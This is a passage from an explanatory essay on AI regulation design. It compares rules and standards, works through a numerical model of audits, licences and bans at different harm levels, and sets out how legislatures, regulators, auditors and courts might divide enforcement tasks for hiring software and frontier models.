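Existing law can burden businesses at least as much as new regulation. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2009), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, point out that courts make mistakes, so companies can't predict when they will have to pay damages, and some will abandon useful products as a result. If the public benefits from a product more than its maker does, the government may do better to study the danger in advance and set safety standards.

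### Write a precise rule or a general standard

Lawmakers also have to decide how precise to make the law. They can write a rule, such as a speed limit, which drivers know before they set out, or a standard, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed, where a court decides afterwards what was reasonable. Kaplow (1992) argues in *Rules Versus Standards* that rules usually cost more to write, while standards cost more to interpret and apply. People are more likely to comply with the law if they can cheaply find out what it requires.

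Suppose a precise rule for hiring software would cost a government 2 million euros to write, and a vague standard would cost each employer an extra 10,000 euros in legal advice. The rule would be cheaper overall if it applied to more than 200 employers. At the same costs, a standard would be far cheaper for regulating five frontier developers. This reasoning favours precise rules for common, stable products and standards for rare or fast-changing ones.

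A ban can be a rule or a standard. New York's dropped ban on releasing models that posed an "unreasonable risk" was a standard, while the EU's ban on emotion recognition at work is much closer to a rule. Kaplow also distinguishes how precisely a law is defined in advance from how complex it is. New York City's formula for the impact ratio is fairly complicated, but an employer can calculate the ratio before using a program.

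Standards have a serious disadvantage when the harm is irreversible, because a court explains what was reasonable only after a disaster. A licence can fix this by having an official apply the standard to a model before its release, and the legislature still doesn't have to write a detailed rule for every future model. However, the release is delayed while the official decides.

### A simple model of the choice

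This model uses invented numbers for illustration. Suppose one in ten uses of an AI system is harmful. A harmless use gives society 10 units of benefit, and a harmful use does H units of harm. Without any rule, the average net benefit of a use is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × H, or 9 − 0.1H.

An audit costs 0.5 per use and prevents 30 percent of the harm. A licence costs 1 and stops 80 percent of the harmful uses, but also 10 percent of the harmless ones. A ban that everyone obeys stops every use, so its value is zero.

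| | Average value | H = 10 | H = 20 | H = 100 | H = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 9 − 0.1H | 8 | 7 | −1 | −91 |
| Audit | 8.5 − 0.07H | 7.8 | 7.1 | 1.5 | −61.5 |
| Licence | 7.1 − 0.02H | 6.9 | 6.7 | 5.1 | −12.9 |
| Ban | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Having no rule is best until H reaches about 17. The audit is best from there to 28, the licence from 28 to 355, and the ban above 355. These results support choosing by severity, but only while everything else stays the same. If one use in a hundred were harmful instead of one in ten, the ban would be best only once H reached almost 4,000.

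Combining the instruments can also work better than using one alone. Suppose regular audits lower the value by another 0.5 and avert 30 percent of the harm that remains under the licence. The value becomes 6.6 − 0.014H, which is better than the licence alone once H exceeds about 83 and better than the ban until H reaches about 471. Following Malgieri and Pasquale's advice to combine licences with audits would therefore keep some fairly dangerous technology legal.

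A risk tier lets lawmakers apply different rules to different uses. If half the uses have an H of 10 and half an H of 1,000, the best single rule is a ban, with a value of zero. If lawmakers ban the dangerous half and leave the rest unregulated, the average value rises to 4. But this gain disappears if companies get more than about 9 percent of the dangerous uses into the unregulated class. Such misclassification matters in the EU, where many providers classify their own systems.

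### When people ignore the ban

The calculation so far assumes that everyone obeys the ban. If instead a share e of the harmful uses continues in secret, while law-abiding people give up all the harmless ones, the value of the ban falls to −0.1eH. When H is 5,000, the ban is worth −500e and the licence is worth −92.9, so the licence is better once e exceeds about 19 percent.

As H rises, this threshold approaches 20 percent, the share of harmful uses that the licence fails to stop. When the harm is extreme, the benefits of harmless uses hardly affect the result, so the better instrument is the one that stops more of the harmful uses.

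A licensing requirement forbids unlicensed use, so a ban enforced equally well should stop at least as many uses. The ban does worse if it leads people to hide uses they would otherwise have submitted for approval. It may also do worse if a licensing authority has staff, records and fees, while nobody has the job of enforcing the ban.

### What the model leaves out

The model adds up benefits and harms, so enough small gains can justify serious harm to a few people. An H of 80 leads to a licence, under which two of every 100 intended uses still harm someone. People who believe that some ways of treating people are never acceptable will reject this calculation. The model also assumes that everyone agrees which uses are harmful. Police may count identifying a wanted man at a protest as a benefit, while other protesters count it as a harm.

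Regulators often can't estimate H either. In meat inspection, which Fry gives as an example of regulation by risk, inspectors know they are protecting consumers and can test for bacteria such as salmonella. For frontier AI, suppose H is usually 50 but has a small chance of being 10,000. If that chance is 2 percent, the average is 249 and the model's result is a licence. If it is 5 percent, the average is about 548 and the result is a ban. Nobody can measure the difference between these two probabilities, so experts with the same evidence could reasonably disagree.

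Politics can change the other numbers. If a budget cut meant that the licence stopped 40 percent of harmful uses instead of 80 percent, the licence would never be the best choice. The audit would be best until H reached about 121, and the ban would be best above that. Companies may also lobby for easier tests, or a government may use its licensing power against its critics. If Selinger and Hartzog are right about facial recognition, permitting a few good uses makes it easier to permit bad ones later.

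### Who should do what

Whatever instrument lawmakers choose, someone has to set the limit, detect breaches, verify compliance, grant any permission and punish offenders. According to LawAI's *Mapping AI Policy*, the more precisely policymakers identify the harm and who can best prevent it, the better an intervention is likely to work. The table applies this to two examples.

| Task | Hiring program | Frontier model |
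|---|---|---|
| Set the limit | The legislature forbids discrimination, and the regulator sets the ratio that triggers an investigation | The legislature names the unacceptable outcomes, and the regulator sets capability thresholds |
| Detect breaches | The employer tracks its results, and the regulator makes inspections | The developer monitors its model, and the regulator investigates reports and tips |
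| Verify compliance | An auditor assigned by the regulator | Independent evaluators with access to the model |
| Permit release or use | Nobody, because there are too many ordinary uses | The regulator, for models above a threshold |
| Punish | The regulator, with a right to go to court | The regulator can halt the model, and a court can impose large penalties |

The legislature should decide questions of value, such as whether employers may read their workers' emotions. The legislature is too slow to update a technical threshold every few months, so a regulator should do that within limits set by law. Companies can suggest tests, but they shouldn't have the final say on the threshold, because a rival's launch would give them a reason to move it.

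A provider can see the same failure across hundreds of customers, while a deployer sees what happens to particular people. Both have reasons not to report problems, so the regulator should also carry out its own inspections and accept complaints. Hartzog also wants legal protection for whistleblowers and for outside researchers who look for abuses.

If a provider makes its system safer, the companies that deploy it may become less watchful. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026) models this reaction to a reporting duty mathematically, with one company that sells AI and another that uses it. In the model, the deployer's lower vigilance offsets part of the safety improvement but never all of it. The result is only theoretical, but it supports placing duties on providers even if deployers then relax a little.

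Auditors should establish facts and leave the decision about release to a public authority. The regulator should assign auditors and pay them from a levy on the industry, to keep them independent. A court is a better authority than a product regulator for an intrusive police operation, such as a live facial recognition search, because the decision depends on whether that particular search is justified.

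Penalties and audits partly substitute for each other. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* gives a formula for how much audits must raise the chance of detection before a vendor will install full safeguards. In simplified form, it is the cost of the safeguards divided by the penalty, minus the chance that someone would discover the problem anyway. If the safeguards cost $2 million, the penalty is $4 million and the chance of discovery without audits is 10 percent, audits must add 40 percentage points. If the penalty is only $1 million, the vendor saves money by skipping the safeguards even when detection is certain.

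The penalty should fall on whoever could have prevented the harm. If a hiring program was biased when the employer bought it and the provider hid the test results, the provider should pay. If the employer ignored the instructions or kept using the program after seeing a bad ratio, the employer should pay.
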